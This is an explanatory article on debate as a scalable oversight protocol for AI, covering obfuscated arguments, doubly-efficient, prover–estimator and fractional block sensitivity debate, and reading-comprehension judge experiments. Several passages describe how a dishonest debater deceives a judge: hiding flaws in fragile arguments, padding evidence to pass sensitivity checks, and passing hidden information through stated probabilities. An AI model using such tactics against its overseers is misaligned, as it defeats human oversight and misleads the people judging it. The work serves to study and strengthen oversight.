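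The researchers were more worried about physics, where they saw no such giveaway. They built obfuscated arguments about floating icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and found no easy way to locate the flaw except to look at every claim. Their honest arguments were also long and fragile. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. When the argument ended and the judge had to decide, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

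The judge can't solve this problem by asking for the reasoning that actually convinced the honest debater. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler. That intuition comes from having solved many problems, and a judge who hasn't solved them can't check it. She added that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

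### What limited debaters can prove

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would turn up a flaw if the argument were wrong. This is possible if the argument is short enough to check in full, or if it is robust, meaning that only a large number of flaws could overturn it. Suppose a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 of its steps are bad. If it does fail, checking 22 steps at random gives about a 90% chance of finding a bad one. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since worked out how the amount of checking needed depends on an argument's fragility.

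When the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can decide only problems in the complexity class MA (Merlin–Arthur), not all of PSPACE or NEXP. In MA, an untrusted prover, Merlin, gives Arthur a proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may use randomness and accept a small chance of error. Without the randomness and error, the class would be NP.

Alice's list of values for a million gates fits this description, since she can write out the whole list and Bob can check it all. A reader of *Debate update* suggested a similar method for ordinary language, in which each debater writes a full argument in advance and the other quotes its unsupported passages. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, though it is close to how people would probably run debates in practice. For arguments that short, a developer could even skip the debate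 and have a model trained to imitate human judgement check every step.

An argument can be too long to write out even when its length is polynomial. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers arguments whose steps make sense to the debaters but not to a person. Suppose an argument has 1,000 such steps and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain, so the version a person could check has a million steps. If Bob can name the bad step, Alice has to explain only that one, and the debaters write out 2,000 steps in total. If neither knows which step is bad, Bob has to go through the explanations of all 1,000, so the debate saves no work.

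Barnes and Christiano expected this limit to matter for many important decisions. An expert can be justified in being 90% confident in an answer that they can't support with an argument a layperson could verify step by step. A trained model may be in the same position if it relies on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. In principle, it could defend the rule by claiming that it worked on both the first and second halves of the training data, and invite its opponent to challenge either claim. Barnes told Filan that the debaters won't remember how well the rule did on each part of the data, so neither will know which half to challenge. She and Christiano thought such knowledge would need some other method of supervision.

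### How often this would happen

The experimental evidence is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that people can produce obfuscated arguments at will. They had come up with some, looked them over, and judged that someone could get good at producing them with practice. They also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

Richard Ngo, who had discussed the work with the team, replied in January 2021 that the results were not very discouraging. The puzzles are meant to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with physics doctorates, and someone who can solve a puzzle one way often can't judge a different approach to it. He thought that expert physicists might learn to refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks of practice. Expertise would also make the logical recipe harder for Alice to use, because at every level she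 needs a new proposition that Bob can't settle, and there are fewer of these if he knows the subject thoroughly. It doesn't help with factoring, where an expert in number theory is as stuck as anyone else.

Ngo also pointed out that the debaters couldn't use predictions and experiments, which have done far more for human knowledge than argument alone. For example, anyone could settle the ice cube question by experiment with a glass of water. He expected harmful plans to have consequences that people could verify in a similar way, though that helps less if the consequences appear only after someone has carried out the plan. Finally, he objected to the team's aim of extracting everything a model knows. People can't put everything they know into words even when they are trying to help, and he thought a method that reliably extracted part of a model's knowledge would still be useful.

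Barnes acknowledged in 2025 that the recipe might not work for arbitrary claims. She also thought her honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics and could have built stronger arguments from independent lines of evidence. But she still saw exceptions. For example, a model that learns to translate without seeing any translations may have no compact argument for its choice of words.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note that obfuscation emerged naturally in the 2020 experiments, and they infer that debaters in some settings are likely to drift towards it. Their protocol is one of several later attempts to limit the damage by restricting the arguments a debater can win with. The 2020 debaters, however, were people deliberately looking for ways to break the rules, and nobody had trained them on verdicts.

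A comment under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that mild versions of the problem are common. For example, when Alice is asked for the best holiday destination, she names the best she has found, but she may know that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can usually win such a debate if he has more time than she does, so the judge can give each side extra time in turn and see whether the answer changes. This would not help with RSA-2048, because a debater who has searched for a factor without success is hardly any closer to finding one.

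## Two protocols designed for debaters with limited computation

The obfuscated arguments problem arises because finding a flaw can take far more computation than hiding one. Two later protocols are designed to remove the advantage this gives a dishonest debater. Doubly-efficient debate, from 2023, requires the debater who proposes an answer to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. Prover–estimator debate, from 2025, allows shorter arguments and requires the opponent only to state how likely each part is to be wrong, without having to find the flaw.

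### One question to a person

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate for tasks like drafting a legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so anyone training a model to write contracts needs to know that every passage is right. But they can't pay lawyers to read every draft closely. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If a task takes T steps, the honest debater needs slightly more than T steps to win (on the order of T log T), even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge has to ask people doesn't grow with T.

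The task is a set of instructions in ordinary language, and some steps need human judgement. In one example, a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn, the instructions are to search the literature, drop any study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the findings. A person has to judge whether a flaw is clear.

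The debate has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down everything she does, including a prediction of what a person would say wherever the instructions need human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one question to a person. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

This is the same method as pointing to one bad gate in a million-gate circuit, except that some gates are now human judgements. Bob can find a wrong step by carrying out the instructions himself.

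Alice can also write the instructions. If someone asks her only whether caffeine helps students learn, she proposes a plan, justifies it and carries it out. Bob can attack any step of the justification or the execution.

Although the judge rules on only one step, human standards affect the whole answer. If people became stricter about what counts as a clear flaw, an honest Alice would have to drop more studies throughout her review, because Bob could point to any one she had wrongly kept. This works only if both debaters can predict what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect models to learn this from their initial training and from earlier debates, but they concede that it may be too much to assume the models can predict every answer accurately.

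They would also keep the debate running after training, with no person taking part. Irving and colleagues' trained system can give its answer without an opponent, but here the user trusts Alice's answer only if Bob doesn't object.

### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so the main version of the protocol treats each human answer as random. Alice might say there is a 75% chance that a person would call a study clearly flawed. A random number then decides whether the review treats it as flawed. Both debaters contribute to the number, so neither can control it. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge puts the question to many people. Bob wins if the share who say "flawed" is too far from 75%. If he never objects, the outcome of Alice's last step stands. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate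 and taking the majority result raises that figure.

The number of human answers the judge needs depends on how quickly small errors add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If no human answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that the whole procedure ends in "yes" changes by less than K × δ. The judge then needs on the order of K² answers.

Suppose a contract passes only if people approve all 1,000 of its clauses. If each clause is certain to be approved, the contract is certain to pass. If each clause has a 99.9% chance of being approved, the contract has only a 37% chance of passing. K is therefore more than 600, and K² is more than 360,000, so asking one person about each of the 1,000 clauses would take less human effort. In general, the protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

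The constants in the proof are not a practical guide, even when K is small. With K = 1, the judge has to detect an error of about a sixth of a percentage point, which requires about 20 million answers in the published protocol. The judge must also tolerate smaller errors, and Holland and colleagues showed that Alice can use this tolerance to pass the judge unrelated information.

### Doing without the second debater

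Doubly-efficient debate still needs one of the two debaters to be honest and able to carry out the task. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that developers may not be able to count on either model being honest. They show that a judge can sometimes use a single untrusted system instead, if changing a small share of the human judgements wouldn't change the result.

Suppose a review rests on a million human judgements, and its conclusion would change only if more than 1% of them were different. If Alice has followed the other instructions correctly but reached a false conclusion, more than 10,000 of her predictions must be wrong. Checking 300 at random will then find at least one error about 95% of the time. Much of the protocol serves to stop her from changing her predictions after she learns which ones the judge will check.

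Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, do this more efficiently by restoring a saved copy of the model before each question, so its answer can't depend on earlier questions. They tested the method with a classifier like the one that judged the 2018 debates about handwritten digits. The checker typically needed about 76 of the classifier's answers to verify computations that used up to 67 million of them. The method fails if the model can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

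In these protocols, the judge accepts or rejects one answer instead of picking a winner. Random checks are of little use when a single wrong judgement can change the result, as in the contract with 1,000 clauses. If people would always give the same answer to the same question, an honest Bob can still win that debate by pointing to the one bad clause.

### Arguments too long to write out

The main limit of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and the result may be far too long. If she instead writes a short version and expands only the step Bob disputes, obfuscated arguments become possible again. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. If she claims to know which ranges contain a factor of RSA-2048, Bob can choose two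 large primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of her the same kind of question about the product. He knows the factors, so he can tell if her answer is wrong.

This works only if Bob can make up realistic problems whose answers he knows. For the proof-of-work puzzles used in cryptography, producing a puzzle together with its solution can be as hard as solving one. A commenter also asked why Alice couldn't say that she didn't know the answer to Bob's problem. According to the reply, this would count against her only if someone could show that the two problems were about equally hard, which nobody knew how to do in general. The reply also mentioned that a protocol with better properties was on its way.

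### Paying for wrong probabilities

That protocol was prover–estimator debate, in which Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, Alice first answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw using Bob's probability then produces a "yes" or a "no", and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.

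Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She divides the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for these, including how they go together. For example, he can say that exactly one of them is false.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each smaller claim true or false, and a rule fixed in advance works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
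5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the next round is about that.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and then says all the smaller claims supporting it are certain. The draw makes the claim true, so he has contradicted himself. If Alice said 30% was too low, she gains 0.7 times the stakes for that round, and Bob loses the same amount.

In the last round, a person judges whether the remaining claim is true, and the debaters' rewards depend on the difference between that judgment and Bob's probability. The stakes rise every round, so Alice can make up for earlier losses if Bob's error is revealed only at the end.

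The payments depend partly on the human answer to the last claim and partly on whether Bob's probabilities agree with each other, so the judge no longer picks a winner directly. Alice has more control than in the 2018 game because she decides both how to divide a claim and which part to pursue.

### Betting on an unknown factor

RSA-2048 has exactly one factor between 1 and its square root. Suppose Alice claims that it has none there. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges that seem equally likely to contain one, and claims that each range contains no factor. Nine of these ten claims are true, but neither debater knows which one is false.

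Bob can run a primality test, so he knows a factor exists and gives Alice's overall claim a 0% chance. He says that exactly one of the ten smaller claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Every draw from this distribution makes one claim false, which is consistent with the 0% he gave the overall claim, so Alice gains nothing in that round.

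Alice now picks a range. If she says that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the range has no factor, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it has one. Her average gain is zero. If she says 90% is too high, the gain and loss switch, so her average is still zero. Dividing the range into ten smaller ones doesn't help her, because Bob can give each new claim a 99% chance.

Under the 2019 rules, Bob would have lost this debate if he couldn't say which range contained the factor. In this protocol, Alice can gain from his probabilities only if she knows more than he does. Lying earns her nothing on average, whereas admitting at the start that RSA-2048 has a factor would have matched Bob's estimate and earned her the opening reward.

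### What Bob has to know

Alice will often know something about which of her claims are weak, so Bob's probabilities must be good enough that no bet she can compute earns her more than a tiny profit on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe such probabilities as indistinguishable, for Alice, from the truth.

Bob can provably achieve this without much more computation than Alice. The proof starts with a Bob who treats every combination of true and false claims as equally likely. If Alice has a bet that beats him on average, his probabilities are adjusted to cancel her advantage, and this repeats until no profitable bet remains. The number of adjustments is limited, and Bob needs only enough computation to repeat them.

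Nobody could build Bob this way, because working out the adjustments requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would have to produce him. The computation he needs also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each division. The factor is 64 for two claims and about 134 million for nine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small fixed number, so the factor doesn't grow with the length of the debate, but it would limit how much evidence Alice could offer at once.

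### What Alice has to be able to argue

An honest Alice must also know whether the smaller claims she makes are true. Her decompositions must be stable, so that small errors in Bob's probabilities for those claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion.

Suppose nine studies all find a drug effective, and the conclusion needs only a majority of them. At least five of the findings would have to be wrong to overturn it. If a dishonest Bob gives the true conclusion a 0% chance, he has to say that at least five findings are false to stay consistent. His probability for at least one finding must therefore be off by 5/9 or more, and Alice can pick that finding and have him penalized for the error.

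If the conclusion needs all nine claims, as a proof needs all its steps, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. That gives each claim a probability of 8/9, so if all nine are true, he is wrong by only 1/9 about each. An honest Bob would say the same about an obfuscated argument, so the rewards can't reliably separate a fragile true argument from a false one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. An error of at most ε in each smaller claim can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. In this example, ρ is 1.8 for the majority and 9 for the proof. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, and the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, ρᵈ is about 19 for the majority and 59,049 for the proof. An earlier version of the paper defined stability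 differently and had an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error and became co-authors.

If both conditions hold for nearly all questions, Alice answers nearly all of them correctly at equilibrium. This guarantee is an average over questions, so she may still be wrong about a particular one. It also assumes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds a good reply to it. A Bob who does well against one dishonest Alice may do badly against another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 avoids both limits.

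If Alice has no stable argument, she does badly even when she is right, so the protocol fails to reward a true answer. However, lying still isn't beneficial on average.

### A disagreement about what the protocol solves

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the work on an alignment forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes, who had named the obfuscated arguments problem with Christiano, replied there. She praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's view much on whether such arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading.

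Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked why. He thought the result should matter a great deal to most people who knew about the problem, because it showed that obfuscation doesn't necessarily let a dishonest debater win. Barnes replied that she had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, and that nobody had denied a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post.

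Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. He added that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped to see more trials with people and datasets designed to test for it. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. The 2026 version of the paper keeps its title but describes the protocol as mitigating the problem.

The theorem about prover–estimator debate is progress for a developer worried about rewarding lies, because an obfuscated argument could win under the 2019 rules. It may not help much if the goal is to answer questions in physics. The honest arguments in the 2019 debates were long and fragile, and prover–estimator debate would reject them, so the debaters would have to find stable ones.

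Other commenters questioned the assumptions about Bob and the judge. One asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving answered that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she works from. The guarantee fails if Alice is much more capable than Bob.

Charlie Steiner asked about a judge who tends to reject any claim that sounds negative. Alice writes the claims and chooses which one reaches the judge, so she can exploit this bias. Bob may then be unable to predict the judge's answers correctly while keeping his probabilities consistent with each other. Irving replied that biases like this could lead to wrong answers even if people judged every branch of the argument. He thought some protocols might resist certain kinds of bias, but that much of the work remained to be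 done.

### Training small language models to play

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used reinforcement learning to train language models in this protocol. The debates were about questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Both debaters started as copies of the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and they later tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion. More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

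Neither debater clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Training hardly changed the prover, so Guan and Hou suspect that an untrained one would have done about as well. With the two larger models, the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero.

In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage. The judge's answers were also noisy, partly because the claims were so poor. A prover that can't write relevant claims can't offer a stable decomposition, and an estimator that always gives 50% provides the prover with little useful information about where to look for errors.

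Guan and Hou conclude that the failure was structural and not just a matter of scale. They argue that even if a game has a good equilibrium, standard training may not reach it. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The main run lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover every fifth one, so the prover had at most 20 updates, and training penalized it for moving away from the original model. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations. Guan and Hou also describe two comparison methods, direct answering and ordinary debate, but give no accuracy results for either.

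The training also differed from the protocol in the theorem, where a person judges only the last claim of each debate. The estimator learned from the stronger models' labels for individual smaller claims, and training rewarded it for accurate probabilities instead of for the prover's losses. It had more direct help than the theory allows and still didn't learn to judge the claims well, which suggests the models were too weak for the task. Guan and Hou kept the debates short and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the experiment didn't test whether the protocol protects against them.

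## How fragile an argument may be before the judge cannot check it

Prover–estimator debate accepts only stable arguments, and it relies on Bob to produce good probabilities for Alice's claims. Fractional block sensitivity debate, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, works for the same arguments but requires much less of Bob. He only has to work out how the conclusion depends on the claims, not which claim is wrong or even how likely each one is to be wrong. The protocol is named after the measure of fragility that he uses.

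Before the debate, its designers fix the number of rounds and set a limit on how fragile an argument may be. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question.
2. She divides the question into smaller ones and answers those too. A rule that everyone accepted in advance combines the smaller answers, and Alice loses if the result doesn't match her original answer.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the smaller answers. If it is more sensitive than the limit allows, Alice loses.
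4. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller questions at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the next round is about that one.
5. After the last round, a person judges the one question that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

### Two thirds of 99 papers

Li and colleagues imagine that Alice has done a social science research project and has to defend a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is reasonable if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says 66 of them meet both conditions.

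If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of exposing her, and with ten picks he would expose her about 95% of the time. He doesn't need to have read any of the papers first.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers qualify. A single wrong paper would overturn the majority, and a random pick finds it only 2% of the time, so Bob may have to check all 50.

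| Papers Alice counts | Wrong papers needed to overturn the majority | Bob's chance of picking one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is the fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability measure ρ from prover–estimator debate. In this example, it is 1 divided by Bob's chance. With a limit of 4, Alice can win by listing 66 papers, but she loses automatically if she lists only 50 or 55, even if every paper on her list qualifies.

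An argument's fragility depends on both the evidence and the rule for combining the answers. If the rule required two thirds of the papers instead of a majority, Alice's 66 would be just enough. One wrong paper would then overturn the conclusion, and ρ would rise from 3.9 to 66.

### Measuring fragility

Alice's 66 papers all count equally, so Bob can pick each one as often as any other. In other arguments, some claims matter more than others, and he has to decide how often to pick each one.

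A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Any 17 of Alice's 66 papers form one. To find ρ, Bob gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B and makes the total as large as possible:

ρ = max Σ w_B

No weight may be negative, and for each claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it must add up to at most 1. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints are all weighted sums.

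ρ is roughly the number of separate places in the argument where a decisive error could be hidden. Among 66 papers, there is room for three non-overlapping groups of 17, with 15 papers left over. If the groups can overlap and each has a fractional weight, the leftover papers count too, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

Every linear program has a counterpart called its dual, and here the two have the same best value. The dual puts a weight tᵢ on each claim i and makes the total as small as possible:

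ρ = min Σ tᵢ

Again, no weight may be negative, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. Bob uses these weights to sample, picking claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers that Alice counts has a weight of 1/17, and the other 33 have a weight of zero.

The rule works because Alice's wrong answers form a sensitive block whenever her conclusion is false, since correcting all of them would reverse the conclusion. The block therefore has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of the wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

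The weights need not be equal. Suppose Alice's conclusion also depends on a definition of what counts as support, and fails if that definition is wrong. The dual gives the definition a weight of 1 and leaves the papers' weights unchanged, so ρ rises only from 3.9 to 4.9. The increase is small because Bob knows where this single point of failure is, and he picks it about 20% of the time. A checker who picked evenly among the 100 claims, as in the random checks that Chen and colleagues use, would pick the definition only 1% of the time.

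The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing in as many blocks as possible and the second as hitting every block with as little weight as possible. The second program, the dual, is essentially what Scott Aaronson had called randomized certificate complexity. There, a verifier expects a particular input and has to confirm it by reading a few randomly chosen positions, much as Bob does with Alice's list of answers.

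### Three rounds

If Bob picks a wrong answer, Alice starts the next round defending a false answer and has to divide it too. Bob then has the same chance of picking a wrong answer again. After d rounds, the person judges a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

Suppose the debate has three rounds and every question divides into 99 smaller ones, so the bottom of the tree has 99³ = 970,299 questions. If ρ is about 4 in each round, as it is when Alice counts two thirds of the papers, Bob exposes a false answer in at least one debate in 4³ = 64. If ρ is 50 in each round, the guarantee falls to one debate in 50³ = 125,000.

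The judge therefore learns very little from a single debate that Alice wins. With ρ at 4, she can give a false answer and still win up to 63 debates out of 64. The judge learns much more when she loses, because an honest Alice with a stable argument never does. To have a 95% chance of catching a false answer, the judge needs about 190 debates with ρ at 4 and about 374,000 with ρ at 50, and a person has to judge one question in each.

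This leaves little room for human error. The theorem defines a correct answer as one that follows from the person's judgements, so the person is never wrong. A real judge might get 1% of the final questions wrong at random. An honest Alice would then have an 85% chance of losing at least once in 190 debates. The judge would need many more debates to distinguish her 1% loss rate from a liar's 2.5%.

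A low ρ is also not enough if there are many rounds. To defend a proof of 1,024 steps, Alice can divide it into two halves that must both be correct, which gives a ρ of only 2. But reaching a single step takes ten rounds, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so Bob gains nothing over checking every step. By the same arithmetic, Alice cannot hide the factor of RSA-2048. Using ten ranges at a time gives a ρ of 10, which is over a limit of 4. Using two would keep ρ under the limit, but she would need about a thousand rounds to reach a single number.

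### Honesty against any opponent

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does. If Alice's answer is true and she has a stable argument for it, she wins every debate however Bob plays. If her answer is false, Bob will expose her over enough debates by following his sampling rule, whatever strategy she uses.

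Unlike the guarantee for prover–estimator debate, both of these hold for each individual question, and Bob's rule is the same against every Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but their paper is purely mathematical and doesn't test it.

Alice still has to find a stable way to divide every question that might come up, and she has to answer all the smaller questions correctly. If she can't find a stable division, honesty may no longer be her best strategy in a single debate.

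Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers qualify and the limit is 4. If Alice lists those 50, she loses at once. If she adds 16 papers that don't qualify and claims 66, her argument passes the check. In a one-round debate, Bob picks one of those 16 papers 24% of the time, so she wins 76% of the time by exaggerating and never by counting correctly. Repeating the debate removes most of this advantage, because she has only about a 5% chance of winning eleven in a row. But if developers used the verdict of each debate as a separate reward, they could train her to exaggerate.

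Even a fully honest Alice may have several stable arguments to choose from. Holland and colleagues showed that in doubly-efficient debate she could pass on hidden information by slightly adjusting the probabilities she stated. She can't do that here because she no longer states probabilities, but she still chooses how to divide each question, and therefore which evidence the judge might see.

### Why a cleverer Bob wouldn't help

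Li and colleagues prove that Bob has no better way of checking 50 papers than reading them if human judgement is a black box, which he and the judge can learn about only by asking one question at a time.

Suppose they check ten of the 50 papers. However they choose them, at least one paper has no more than a 20% chance of being checked. If that paper is the one that doesn't qualify, then at least 80% of the time they will see exactly what they would have seen if Alice were right.

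The general proof extends this to the whole tree. If every division has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that is right 95% of the time, whether Alice's answer is true or false, needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ human judgements. For three rounds (d = 3), that is 58 if ρ is 4 and 112,500 if ρ is 50. Li and colleagues' protocol needs a few times as many, so no other protocol can do asymptotically better. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, had developed the theory of how such measures multiply when the output of one function feeds into another.

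The proof makes several assumptions that favor the judge: Bob is honest and works with the judge, they can both see the whole tree, and they can use each answer to decide what to ask next. It applies to each particular question, not just the hardest ones. But it assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, because if they were all the same, one answer would settle everything.

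The bound counts Bob's queries together with the judge's, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which a person may have to answer only one question. The debaters in that protocol might still have to work through all 970,299 questions to find the right one to ask.

Fragile arguments therefore exceed the debaters' capacity before they exceed the judge's. An AI system that can predict a person's answers could plausibly make the 125,000 checks required when ρ is 50 and the debate has three rounds. With ten rounds, a ρ of 4 requires about a million checks, but a ρ of 50 requires about 10¹⁷.

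### True answers with no stable argument

The judge has the most trouble checking close calls and long chains of reasoning. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover–estimator debate, Barnes pointed out that an argument can make up for being less stable by being more compact. In her view, the deciding factor is how quickly the judge gains evidence about which debater is dishonest as the debate moves down the tree. The formula ρᵈ quantifies this.

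Li and colleagues regard the restriction as natural because people's judgements are imprecise, and an argument that fails if a single judgement is wrong deserves suspicion. This is a good reason to distrust a majority of 50 papers out of 99. It is less useful for a legal contract, where every clause has to be right, not just most of them.

Pfau, who had questioned Barnes about the earlier protocol, suggested a way to test how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would argue about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses some other theorem, and only they would see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

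Repetition can make some fragile arguments less fragile. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the tree. The method goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable computations from unreliable parts.

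*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that independence is hard to establish. Evidence that looks separate can come from the same source, and different judges tend to share the same biases. Suppose all 66 of Alice's papers rely on one faulty dataset. Bob can expose her by picking any of them, provided the judge notices the fault. If the fault isn't visible in any single paper, the judge will approve whichever one Bob picks, and adding more papers won't help.

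### Opening the black box

The lower bound holds only when human judgement is a black box, so improving on it requires knowing more about how the judgements relate to each other.

For mathematics, part of the answer may be to have a computer do the checking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who designed prover–estimator debate, suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A fragile proof of 1,024 steps would then count as one claim that a program can verify. The debaters would still argue about the less exact claims around it, including whether the formal statement means what Alice says it means.

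Chen and colleagues show that if human judgement followed a polynomial of low degree, a checker would need only one query, however fragile the argument. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if Alice draws a line that differs from the true one, comparing the two at a random point will almost certainly reveal it. Low-degree polynomials behave in a similar way. Alice could encode all her predictions in another such polynomial, and a single false prediction would make it wrong almost everywhere. As with Shamir's method, though, the random point would hardly ever correspond to a question that a person could answer. They see databases as a more realistic use, and the result as a first step towards handling any source of answers that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

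A protocol might also make more use of what Bob knows. Experts often have concepts that let them tell quickly whether a step is sound, and Barnes hopes for a protocol that could detect when the debaters have this kind of understanding. Bob could then go straight to the flaw in a long and fragile argument, and his failure to find one would count in the argument's favour. The protocol would need a way to show the judge that Bob would have found a flaw if there were one. Li and colleagues also wonder whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could help, but they have no method for using it.

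They think it implausible that anyone could apply the algebraic methods directly to people, because that would require access to the code behind human judgement. But developers have the code of a model trained to predict people's verdicts, like the one Irving and colleagues proposed as a judge for most training debates. Algebraic methods could in principle verify a long computation that relies on such a model. They would establish what follows from the model's predictions, so the answer could still be wrong wherever those predictions differ from what a person would decide.

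## Human judges deciding questions about a story they have not read

The proofs assume that human judgements are right. To test people as judges, researchers needed questions with known answers that a judge couldn't settle alone. Between 2022 and 2024, several teams took such questions from QuALITY, the multiple-choice reading test that Guan and Hou later used for training. Most of its stories are science fiction and about 5,000 words long. For each question, the experimenters kept the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and assigned a debater to defend each.

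In one question, judges had to identify the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line from the story, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged. The side with the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically set such a condition. The other side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's assurance that its masters only want to question and examine the humans.

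A judge who hasn't read the story can't confirm that bounty hunters never appear in it, but can see that the new quotation fits one answer better than the other.

### Quotations helped, but arguments didn't

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short passages from the story. When a judge picked the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

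The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question to search the whole story and choose an answer. With only the story, they were right 62.5–70.2% of the time, depending on how the experimenters had chosen the wrong answer. When they also saw the passages the writers had picked, accuracy rose to 72.3–74.0%. When the arguments were added, accuracy fell to 67.7–71.7%. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the judges who replied said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

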